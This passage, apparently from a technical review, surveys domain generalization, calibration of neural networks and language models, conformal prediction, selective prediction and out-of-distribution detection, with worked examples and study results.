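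On Colored MNIST, the problem IRM was designed for, it beat ordinary training by almost 12 points when its settings were chosen using target data. The advantage disappeared when the settings were chosen using the training domains, because the settings that score best there let the network use colour. On the other six datasets, IRM was behind by nearly two points on average even when tuned on the target. So IRM can work, but a developer needs target labels to tune it, and with target labels there are simpler options. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly say that the easiest practical solution for cartoons is to collect a small labelled set of them.

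### Replies and newer tests

Salaudeen and colleagues (see the previous section) argue that ordinary training looks best on benchmark datasets because the harmful shortcuts in them never change between training and test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) objects to starting from a network already trained on labelled photographs, which can leak information about the test. It recommends pretraining without labels, or no pretraining at all, and testing on more than one domain.

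*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead argues that gains in the hardest domains existed but were "invisible through the lens of average performance". It proposes reporting a model's performance across the whole range of test domains, including the worst few. This is closer to what a hospital needs to know, but it requires many domains, and the PACS dataset has only four.

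*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that if P(Y|X) differs between domains (concept shift), a single classifier trained on the pooled data is worse than one that also receives information about the domain. The X-rays labelled by different rules in New York and Indiana are an example. Using the second classifier requires useful information about the new domain, such as which labelling rule it follows.

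The newest test results mostly match DomainBed's. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video with sound. They conclude that special methods offer only marginal improvements over ordinary training, though some of the gains they report are a little larger than that suggests. The best method for diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, MOOSA, averaged 78.2%, against 69.9% for ordinary training. The best gain was about five points on one set of kitchen videos and one point in sentiment analysis.

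Picking the right method is difficult. MBCD had the best average on the kitchen videos with some combinations of inputs, but it came last on the motors, below ordinary training. All the methods were also far less accurate than a model trained on labelled data from the target motors, which was right 99.9% of the time.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested models that recognise activities from a phone's motion sensors. No special training objective significantly beat ordinary training, and several did significantly worse in one of the two settings. The most reliable alternative, ERM++, had a statistically insignificant lead of 0.8 points. A developer who has tuned ordinary training carefully has little reason to expect much from a special objective, unless tests on labelled data from a realistic target show that it helps.

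### Broad pretraining

Pretraining makes fewer inputs unfamiliar to a model. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, and training brings each image's numbers close to those of its own caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no training on labelled examples for the task.

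Miller and colleagues found a linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on shifted data. CLIP was unusual because it was more accurate on shifted data than this relationship predicted. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) calls such a gain effective robustness, meaning movement towards a model that does equally well on both kinds of data.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that the source of the training images made a large difference to CLIP's robustness. It also tested whether the main cause was that captions teach a model what things are, and ruled this out, along with the size of the training set and the training objective. According to the review in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), other researchers matched CLIP's effective robustness by pretraining on images without text, and enlarging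 the pretraining set did not necessarily help.

That leaves open whether broad data teach a model to generalize or just include the kinds of images used in the test. If CLIP has seen thousands of sketches, a benchmark of sketches is not out-of-distribution for it. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, cite earlier findings that CLIP does better on images that resemble its pretraining data, and that having the test domains in those data makes a substantial difference. In their own experiments, resemblance only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. How closely the pretrained model already matched an image to the text of its correct label was a much better predictor.

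I would not read that as a refutation of the overlap explanation.

The match between image and label is close to a measure of whether CLIP can already label the image correctly. Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about what produces a strong match. Overlap with the pretraining data could be one cause.

Pretraining helps less with inputs that are rare on the web. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that pretrained models, including CLIP, did much worse on noisy images of digits than networks trained from scratch, although all did equally well on clean ones. The paper suggests that this is because such noise is rare in the pretraining data. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), CLIP models fine-tuned on wildlife-camera images were no more robust than models pretrained on ImageNet, despite CLIP's much larger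 pretraining dataset. The same may be true for medical scans and factory sensors, so a hospital should test whether pretraining makes its model more robust before relying on it.

### How fine-tuning can undo the gain

Most users need to fine-tune a pretrained model for their own task, and this can destroy part of what they wanted from it. Teterwak and colleagues ran an open version of CLIP on five of the DomainBed datasets:

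| Method | Average of five datasets | PACS (photographs, art, sketches) | TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 97.0% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.5% | 85.2% | 39.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 83.2% | 39.6% |
| Weight averaging (MPA) | 73.6% | 94.3% | 50.7% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 96.8% | 58.5% |
| Training that includes the target domain | 86.8% | 97.2% | 92.4% |

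On PACS, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by almost 12 points. Fine-tuning usually begins with a new, untrained last layer, whose early mistakes cause large changes in the layers below. Those changes suit the training domains and can erase features that are useful only in the target domain. Training the last layer alone before training the whole network is meant to prevent this, but in this comparison it raised the average only to 66.3%.

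Weight averaging works better. MPA fine-tunes in the usual way and, after an initial period, keeps a running average of the network's weights, which becomes the final model. The usual explanation is that the average lies in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error, and that a model in such a region also loses less when the data shift. CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original pretrained ones, in the simplest form

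θ = (1 − α) · θ_pretrained + α · θ_fine-tuned

and also penalises outputs that stray from what the pretrained text model implies.

CLIPood beat ordinary fine-tuning by 12.6 points, far more than any average gain in the original DomainBed study. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings each method's inventors recommended instead of tuning all the methods equally, so part of the lead may come from better settings. CORAL, which does nothing to protect the pretrained features, did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

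The gains are concentrated on images that the pretrained CLIP model already matched well to their labels. Teterwak and colleagues split the test images by how good that match was. For the well-matched images, CLIPood scored 6 points below the model trained on the target domain, and for the rest it scored 19 points below. On the wildlife cameras, the overall gap was 34 points.

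## Does a stated probability of 80% mean right 80% of the time?

Often it doesn't. The probabilities neural networks give tend to be higher than their accuracy justifies, and the gap usually grows on data that differs from the training data. A simple correction works as long as new cases resemble the ones developers used to fit it. Current language models are almost perfectly calibrated on some tasks and severely overconfident on others.

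### Why the number matters

As with the hospital alarm, when to act depends on how much harm each mistake does, so a wrong probability can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a bank loses €500 on average when it lets a fraudulent payment through, and spends €25 to check a payment. If p is the probability of fraud, checking saves money on average when p × 500 > 25, so the bank should check every payment with a fraud probability above 5%. If the model assigns a 3% fraud probability to a group of payments of which 8% are fraudulent, the bank lets them all through unchecked and loses an average of €40 per payment to save €25. A bank with different costs could change the threshold without retraining the model, but only if the probabilities are right.

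Some users only need a score that ranks cases correctly. A fraud team that can check 100 payments a day, for example, needs to find the 100 most suspicious ones, and the score doesn't have to be a probability for that. The Epic sepsis score ranked patients fairly well at all four sites that tested version 2, but the same score corresponded to a different risk at each site.

### Measuring calibration

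A model is calibrated if, for every value of p,

P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators group predictions by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here are 1,000 hypothetical predictions:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
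|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 480 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 260 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

The model is overconfident in the first row and underconfident in the second. These errors partly cancel in the averages, so the average stated probability (0.78) is only 0.04 above the fraction of predictions that were right (0.74).

Models output many different probabilities, so evaluators sort them into bins, often ten or fifteen. The measured ECE depends on where the bins begin and end and on the number of cases. If a model's 80% predictions are right 80% of the time in the long run, a sample of 100 of them will usually contain between about 72 and 88 correct ones. Because of this variation, even a perfectly calibrated model usually gets an ECE above zero.

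ECE has a worse weakness. A model that stated 0.74 for all 1,000 predictions would have an ECE of zero, and nobody could use it to decide which answers to doubt. The Brier score avoids this. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is smallest when p = q, so a forecaster does best by stating the true chance. The second term is small when q is close to 0 or 1, which rewards separating the nearly certain cases from the doubtful ones.

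| Forecast | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.194 |
| Same number for everything (0.74) | 0 | 0.192 |
| Corrected (0.80 and 0.65) | 0 | 0.187 |

By this measure, the original probabilities are slightly worse than the useless constant, and the corrected ones are better than both. A model can also get a lower Brier score just by being right more often, so a difference between two models' scores may be mostly unrelated to calibration.

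### Two sources of uncertainty

A stated probability of 50% can have two different causes. The outcome may be inherently uncertain, as with a fair coin, and then more training data won't help. Or the model may have seen too few similar cases, as with a bent coin that nobody has tossed yet. Researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic. The boundary between them depends on which inputs the model receives. Two patients with identical X-rays may have different diseases, and adding a blood test as an input could distinguish them when training on more X-rays could not.

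The distinction matters in practice because one kind of uncertainty calls for more labels, while the other calls for a new input or has to be accepted. A single probability doesn't show which kind is present. Ordinary training also doesn't make a network less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so it can assign a 99% probability to its prediction for an image unlike anything in its training set.

### Temperature scaling and ensembles

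According to Dogah (2026), *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern deep networks were much more overconfident than earlier designs. This is partly because once a network gets nearly all its training cases right, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident about them. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked this during training in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. An image network trained for 200 passes through the data had its lowest calibration error at pass 60. After that, its accuracy barely improved while its calibration got worse. Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, showed the same pattern when they fine-tuned it on science questions.

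Changing the training objective improves calibration. In Xie and colleagues' comparison on a set of small photographs in 100 categories, ordinary training gave an ECE of 9.2%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to cases the network already gets right, reduced it to 1.8%, and accuracy fell by about one point.

Guo and colleagues proposed a cheaper remedy that leaves the trained network alone. A classifier computes a raw score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant T first:

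p = softmax(z / T)

With two possible answers and scores of 4 and 0, the network assigns a probability of 98% to the first answer. Dividing the scores by T = 2 lowers this to 88%. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy does too. Developers choose the T that makes the true labels most probable on labelled cases they kept out of training.

No single temperature can correct both errors in the worked example above. Assuming two possible answers, lowering 0.9 to 0.80 takes a T of about 1.6, while raising 0.6 to 0.65 takes a T of about 0.65. Isotonic regression can correct both because it fits any rising curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies, but it generally needs more labelled cases.

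A deep ensemble is several networks, usually of the same design, trained from different random starting values. Developers average the networks' probabilities. The networks mostly agree on familiar inputs and disagree more on unfamiliar ones, so the average is less confident on unfamiliar inputs, as it should be. The disagreement also helps to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If two networks both give a probability of 50%, their average is 50% with an entropy of 0.69, and each network's own forecast has the same entropy. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is again 50% with an entropy of 0.69, but each network's own forecast has an entropy of only 0.20. The remaining 0.49 comes from their disagreement, which suggests that the training data weren't enough to determine the answer.

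This works only if the members make different mistakes. If all of them learned to associate cows with grass, they will agree on the wrong answer for a cow on a beach.

### Calibration on shifted data

A weakness of temperature scaling is that developers fit T on familiar data. According to Dogah, Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up. Xie and colleagues cite the same study as finding that corrections made after training do poorly under shift.

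Many later tests used artificially damaged images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used real shifts instead. Their eight tasks included mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and eye photographs from the United States, India and France. They trained 420 models, some from scratch and some from pretrained networks such as CLIP. They used five training objectives and compared them with a range of corrections applied after training.

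Pretrained networks were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction the researchers applied after training. Ensembles of three models were also better calibrated than single models. With a correction, the training objective made no consistent difference. Without a correction, combining label smoothing and entropy regularisation, two methods that discourage extreme probabilities, worked best. On two of the datasets, this combination halved the ECE under shift compared with ordinary training.

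For single models, the researchers added photographs of textures, such as fabric and stone, to the data for fitting the temperature, and labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every category. This improved calibration under shift on every dataset, which is surprising because the photographs had nothing to do with tumours or chest X-rays. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a method designed specifically for shift.

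I think the textures simply make the model less confident about everything, because an equal-chances label always pulls T upward and T applies to every input. That helps on shifted data, where the model was overconfident, but it can hurt on familiar data, where it wasn't. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on several datasets. This explanation would also account for why the textures often made ensembles worse, since averaging has already lowered their confidence. If this is right, the model has not learned to recognise unfamiliar images, and a developer who uses the textures is assuming that the data will shift.

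They advise practitioners to start from a pretrained network and, if the budget allows, to train several and temperature-scale each one on ordinary data before averaging them. With a single model, they recommend adding unrelated images to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary cases. These are good defaults, but a hospital still needs local labels to measure how far off its own probabilities are, because the same method left quite different errors on different datasets.

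### When the labellers disagree

All of this assumes that each case has one correct answer. Dogah tested temperature scaling on two kinds of data where people disagree. The first was 10,000 small photographs with about 51 human labels each. The second was pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If 55 people choose one answer and 45 another, a model that gives the majority answer a probability of 99% fails to reflect their disagreement, even though the standard test counts its answer as correct.

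Dogah fitted T twice for each model, once to the single accepted label and once to the full spread of human answers, and scored both against the spread. The temperature fitted to the spread was higher and gave a better Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The average improvement was only 0.003 for photographs but 0.079 for sentences. On one of the two sentence sets, the score for BERT-large, a language model from 2018, fell from 0.318 to 0.265.

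Some of the second temperature's advantage was built in, because Dogah fitted it to the same measure and kind of data used for the scoring. The sentence set also consists of unusually ambiguous examples. The direction of the result is still believable, and it fits the two sources of uncertainty, since disagreement among labellers belongs to the outcome and more training data doesn't remove it. The claim that the problem grows with model size is much weaker. It held on one sentence set and reversed on the other, and the largest model tested had only 340 million parameters.

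A user has to decide whether the probability should mean the chance that the model matches the accepted label or the share of experts who would agree with its answer. For one model, fitting the temperature T to the spread of expert opinion raised the expected calibration error (ECE) against the accepted labels from 0.091 to 0.130.

### Reading confidence out of a language model

An image classifier gives a probability for each category. A language model writes text, and there are three common ways to get a confidence score from it.

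The first uses token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text, so for a multiple-choice question one can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. This is harder with free text, because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Many commercial providers also don't reveal these probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*.

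A user can also ask the model for a percentage. This works with any model and takes very little extra computation, but the number is generated text and may depend on how the request is worded.

The third way is to ask the same question, say, ten times, group the answers by meaning, and take the share of the most common one. This takes ten times as much compute, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. The share also needn't match any sensible probability. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can correctly repeat that a coin lands heads 70% of the time but don't produce heads at that rate when asked to toss it.

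Developers can train a model to predict whether its answer will be right. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to do this, using factual multiple-choice questions. The trained confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other subjects it tracked only how consistently the model gave the same answer. So it probably won't reveal mistakes that a model makes consistently in a new subject.

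### What post-training does

After learning from huge amounts of text, a language model goes through further training to make it useful. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Hu et al. and ffrench-Constant et al. both cite evidence that this distorts the model's token probabilities. This is unsurprising, because the training optimises for what people prefer rather than how often an answer is true.

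Another form rewards the model for a right answer and gives nothing for a wrong one. If the model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, a guess scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. The model therefore learns to guess, and the reward doesn't discourage it from sounding certain. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that such rewards worsen calibration. A reward based on the Brier score would remove this incentive, since honest probabilities score best. Training a model to admit ignorance may also make it withhold things it knows. Hu and colleagues report that methods which reward expressions of uncertainty reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

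More reasoning before the answer doesn't reliably fix miscalibration either. *ConfidenceBench* found a better Brier score for GPT-5 at standard effort (0.117) than at low effort (0.141), but no further gain at high effort (0.121). *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence before and after solving a problem, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially less calibrated on logic questions after working through them.

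### How well current models are calibrated

*ConfidenceBench* put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, most of them now superseded. Brier scores for stated percentages, where lower is better, ran from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and so must have been much better at telling right answers from wrong ones to reach almost the same score, but one person's result may not be typical.

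Newer models are better calibrated on some tasks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models whether 198 portraits were real photographs. Among the models available in June 2026, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by up to 29 points. The best models released in July had almost no gap or were slightly underconfident. They were also eight or nine points more confident when right than when wrong.

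Results differ on other tasks. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer 41 questions from financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, state its chances, and then try. It settled nine of the 87 that were suitable for the test. That is remarkable mathematics, but a success rate of about 10% is far below the 50% minimum it was asked to apply, so its forecasts were poor.

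| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 |
| Financial documents (Sánchez) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% | +15.6 |
| Financial documents (Sánchez) | Claude Fable 5 | 91.8% | 89.4% | +2.4 |
| Portraits (Kim and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 92.8% | +0.1 |
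| Portraits (Kim and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5 | 82.9% | 88.6% | −5.7 |

Each row has a limitation. The conjecture test selects for overconfidence because a model that keeps only the problems it rates highly tends to keep those it has overrated. Sánchez's grading software sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because of its format, so part of the 16-point gap may come from grading errors. The portrait gaps compare only averages, in which errors can cancel out, and they apply to a test that gives fakes half the weight. Fable 5 spotted every fake but also called 23% of the real photographs fake. If only one portrait in a hundred were fake, about 96% of its "fake" verdicts would be wrong, and confidence that matched its accuracy on the balanced test would be far too high.

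The ranking of models also changes between tasks. Fable 5 was better calibrated than GPT-5.6 Sol on the financial documents. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), where models extracted facts from police reports of road crashes, GPT-5.6 Sol had a calibration error of 0.003 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.028. Both errors are small, but a buyer who relied on one study to choose the better-calibrated model would have chosen the worse one for the other task. Forecasting contests, which a later section covers, test stated probabilities on another kind of question.

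Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, had two of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models and four models from other companies check 9,852 texts for false or inconsistent statements. The models were generally overconfident, and the GPT-6 models were more overconfident than the rest.

Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful for ranking. In the conjecture test, the stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.71, though this estimate is rough because there were only nine successes. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to start with those, while expecting about four solutions rather than the 13 or more that the stated probabilities implied.

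## Can a system guarantee its error rate, or decline to answer?

A system can guarantee an average error rate as long as new cases resemble the labelled cases its developers used to set it up. It can also make fewer mistakes by passing doubtful cases to a person. Neither approach needs the model's probabilities to be correct. But both can fail under distribution shift, and a system can meet its guaranteed average while being nearly always wrong for one group of patients.

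### Prediction sets from 99 labelled cases

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a prediction set, a list of possible answers. The user chooses how often the list may leave out the true answer, say 10% of the time, and the method works out how long the lists have to be. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, which works with any trained model. With 99 labelled cases that the model did not see in training, it goes like this:

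1. For each case, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. If the model gave the true answer 90%, the score is 0.1; if it gave 20%, the score is 0.8.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with n cases and an error level of α, the cut-off is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
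3. For a new case, list every answer whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so the set includes every answer with a predicted probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 20% for heart failure and 10% for a blood clot, the set is pneumonia and heart failure. For a patient with 40%, 35% and 25%, it includes all three, and the doctor can tell from the larger set that the model is less sure.

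The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Suppose the new patient's score for the true diagnosis is added to the other 99. If all 100 cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. (Tied scores can only raise this chance.) The cut-off is the 90th smallest of the 99 old scores. If the new score is at or below the cut-off, at most 89 scores are lower, so it is among the 90 smallest of all 100. If it is above the cut-off, at least 90 are lower, so it is not. The formal proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses this step.

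The calibration cases have to be new to the model because a model usually fits its own training cases too well. Calibrating on those training cases would make both the scores and the cut-off too low.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of random noise would give 90% coverage, but the sets would be random lists of answers, long enough to include the right one 90% of the time. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, notes that small models in particular tend to produce uninformative sets, and develops a way to pass some inputs from a small model to a larger one.

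### What the 90% leaves out

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With one particular set of 99 cases, long-run coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most purposes, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over patients. In their example, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the prediction sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B. Overall coverage is still the promised 90%. Coverage can also differ between outcomes. In a hospital where 2% of patients are ill, a system that answered "well" for everyone would have 98% coverage and miss every ill patient.

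A developer can fix this by calibrating each group or each outcome separately, using a cut-off taken only from its own cases. With calibration by outcome, the system checks "ill" against the cut-off from ill patients and "well" against the cut-off from well patients, then lists whichever answers pass. The 90% guarantee then holds for each group or outcome that has enough labelled cases.

Individuals can't get the same guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input without assumptions about the distribution. When patients are measured in detail, hardly any two are alike, so the calibration data may contain nobody like the current patient, and the method could miss the correct illness more than 10% of the time for such patients. A doctor who tells a patient "there is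 a 90% chance that your illness is on this list" is claiming more than the method proves. Given this limit, *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies ways to measure how far a given system falls short. A simple check is to compute coverage separately for short and long lists, or for each age group.

### Repairs for shifted data

After a distribution shift, the new case is no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the 90% guarantee may not hold. Importance weighting can correct for this when the shift is a covariate shift. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system that predicts disease from MRI scans. It is calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults but used on a population with 5% infants and 95% adults. Each infant's score therefore gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each adult's gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The cut-off is the score at which the accumulated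 weight reaches 90% of the total, which includes the new patient's weight.

This weighting restores the guarantee if P(Y|X) is unchanged and the weights are exactly right. The proof doesn't cover errors in estimated weights. If the new hospital defines the disease differently, P(Y|X) changes and reweighting won't restore the guarantee.

When the data drift gradually, developers can instead give more weight to recent cases. Coverage then falls short of 90% by at most twice the weighted average distance between each old case's distribution and today's, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If every case given any weight comes from a distribution within 0.02 of today's, coverage is at least 86%. Nobody knows these distances in practice, so the result is a good reason to prefer recent data but doesn't give a hospital a coverage figure it can rely on.

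Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method adjusts the error level α after every prediction:

new α = old α + γ(0.10 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine successes. After 10,000 predictions, the average error rate is provably within one percentage point of 10%, however the data change.

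This requires the system to learn the true answer soon after each prediction, which is realistic for tomorrow's temperature but not for a cancer that may take five years to appear. The guarantee is also weak because it covers only the long-run average error rate. A system could satisfy it by listing every possible answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time, or by making most of its mistakes in a single month.

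### Declining to answer

In selective prediction, a system gives a single answer for each case but abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 80 wrong. The developers send the 200 cases with the lowest confidence to a person, and these include 56 of the 80 errors. The model now makes 24 errors in 800 answers, so its error rate falls from 8% to 3%.

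All the improvement comes from the ranking. If the developers had picked the 200 cases at random, they would have removed about 16 errors, leaving 64 in 800, which is still 8%. With a perfect ranking, all 80 errors would have been among the 200. The person will also make mistakes, probably more than usual because these are the hard cases. If the person gets 20 of the 200 wrong, the hospital ends up with 44 errors in total.

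Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, breaks the gap between a real system and the perfect ranking into five sources of error. These include outcomes that no model can predict, models that are too simple for the task, and confidence scores that put cases in the wrong order. Calibration alone can't fix the order. Replacing every 90% with 80% and every 60% with 65% makes the scores match actual accuracy more closely but sends the same 200 cases to the person. Rabanser gets a better ordering by comparing the predictions of versions of the model saved during training and treating a case as doubtful if its prediction kept changing. This takes much less computation than training a whole ensemble.

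People can also misuse abstention. Rabanser shows that a company could train a model to appear uncertain about chosen people and so deny them a service, while the model's accuracy stays high. An outside auditor can look for cases where the model's confidence is suspiciously far below its accuracy. Rabanser adds a cryptographic proof that the company runs the same model the auditor examined.

A selective system can have a guaranteed error rate too. If the 24 errors in 800 answers come from a fresh random sample, the true error rate is below about 4.2% with 95% confidence. This holds only if the developers fixed the threshold before drawing the sample. If they tried several thresholds on the same cases and kept the best, this bound is too optimistic.

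Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured how much a system has to abstain to earn such a guarantee. They tested one model on each of four tasks:

| Task | Right when it answers everything | Answer rate, 70% guaranteed right | Answer rate, 80% guaranteed | Answer rate, 90% guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderating comments | 89% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 86% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
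| Choosing software tools | 83% | 100% | 79% | 17% |
| Recommending films | 76% | 100% | 65% | 32% |

The tool-choosing model was more accurate than the film recommender but could answer only about half as often at the 90% level. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful a model will be under a strict target. A company that held its tool-choosing agent to the 90% level would have to send five out of six requests to people or a better model.

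### Abstaining after a shift

These guarantees assume that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the sample. Priye and colleagues deliberately broke that assumption using a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, including out-of-scope requests, which the assistant has no function for. The target was 90% correct answers.

One experiment raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, which is a label shift. Another left the requests unchanged and turned a fraction of the model's confident, correct answers into errors, which is a concept shift.

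| Change | Remedy | Answers that were right | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with the exact proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Outcomes change, 5% severity | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Outcomes change, 10% severity | New labels | No answers | 0% |

Without correction, only 75.3% of answers were right after the label shift. Reweighting with the exact label proportions met the target, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. A real operator would have only estimated proportions, and with those the system answered more requests but missed the target.

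Reweighting cannot help when only the outcomes change, because the inputs are as common as before and every weight is 1. New labels helped with the milder change, but the system had to decline about half of the requests. With the larger change, it could not certify any answers even with them. A monitor that checked a sample of the answers was too slow to prevent harm. It caught an even smaller change, of 2.5%, only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks.

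The experiment is artificial, and it is a harsh test of selective prediction because all the new errors are among the confident answers. A real change in outcomes might also affect doubtful cases, which the system already passes to a person. But the weakness is general, because a model computes its confidence from the input. If the right answer changes and the input doesn't, the confidence stays the same.

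### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system may also abstain because an input looks unlike the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores how unusual each input is, based for instance on its distance from the training cases, and flags inputs above a threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates show how to set that threshold with the conformal method. Setting it from the scores of familiar inputs ensures that the detector flags at most, say, 5% of such inputs. The method uses only the inputs, so it needs no labels.

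The 5% limit applies to false alarms. The detector could still miss every unfamiliar input, because it catches only those that happen to score high.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can guarantee, in general, that a detector trained on enough familiar data will perform close to the best possible, whatever unfamiliar data appear later. Suppose a hospital will get a new scanner, and some of its images will look exactly like images from the old one. Whether the detector should flag these lookalikes depends on how many will come from each scanner. The training data come only from the old scanner, so they are the same whether the new scanner later produces a few of the lookalikes or nearly all of them. The best rule differs between the two cases, so an algorithm that sees identical training data in both can't be close to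 the best in each.

They also proved that detection is learnable under some conditions, for example when there are finitely many possible inputs, familiar and unfamiliar ones never overlap, and the class of models is flexible enough. Detectors can still be useful despite the theorem, but a developer has to say which unfamiliar inputs to expect and test the detector on those.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some of a model's errors. An X-ray from a hospital that defines pneumonia differently can look ordinary, so the detector would not flag it, even if the model's answer is wrong under that hospital's definition. The detector would also flag inputs that the model handles correctly, such as a cartoon cat that a model trained only on photographs still recognizes, and this wastes someone's time.

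### Sharing the work with radiologists

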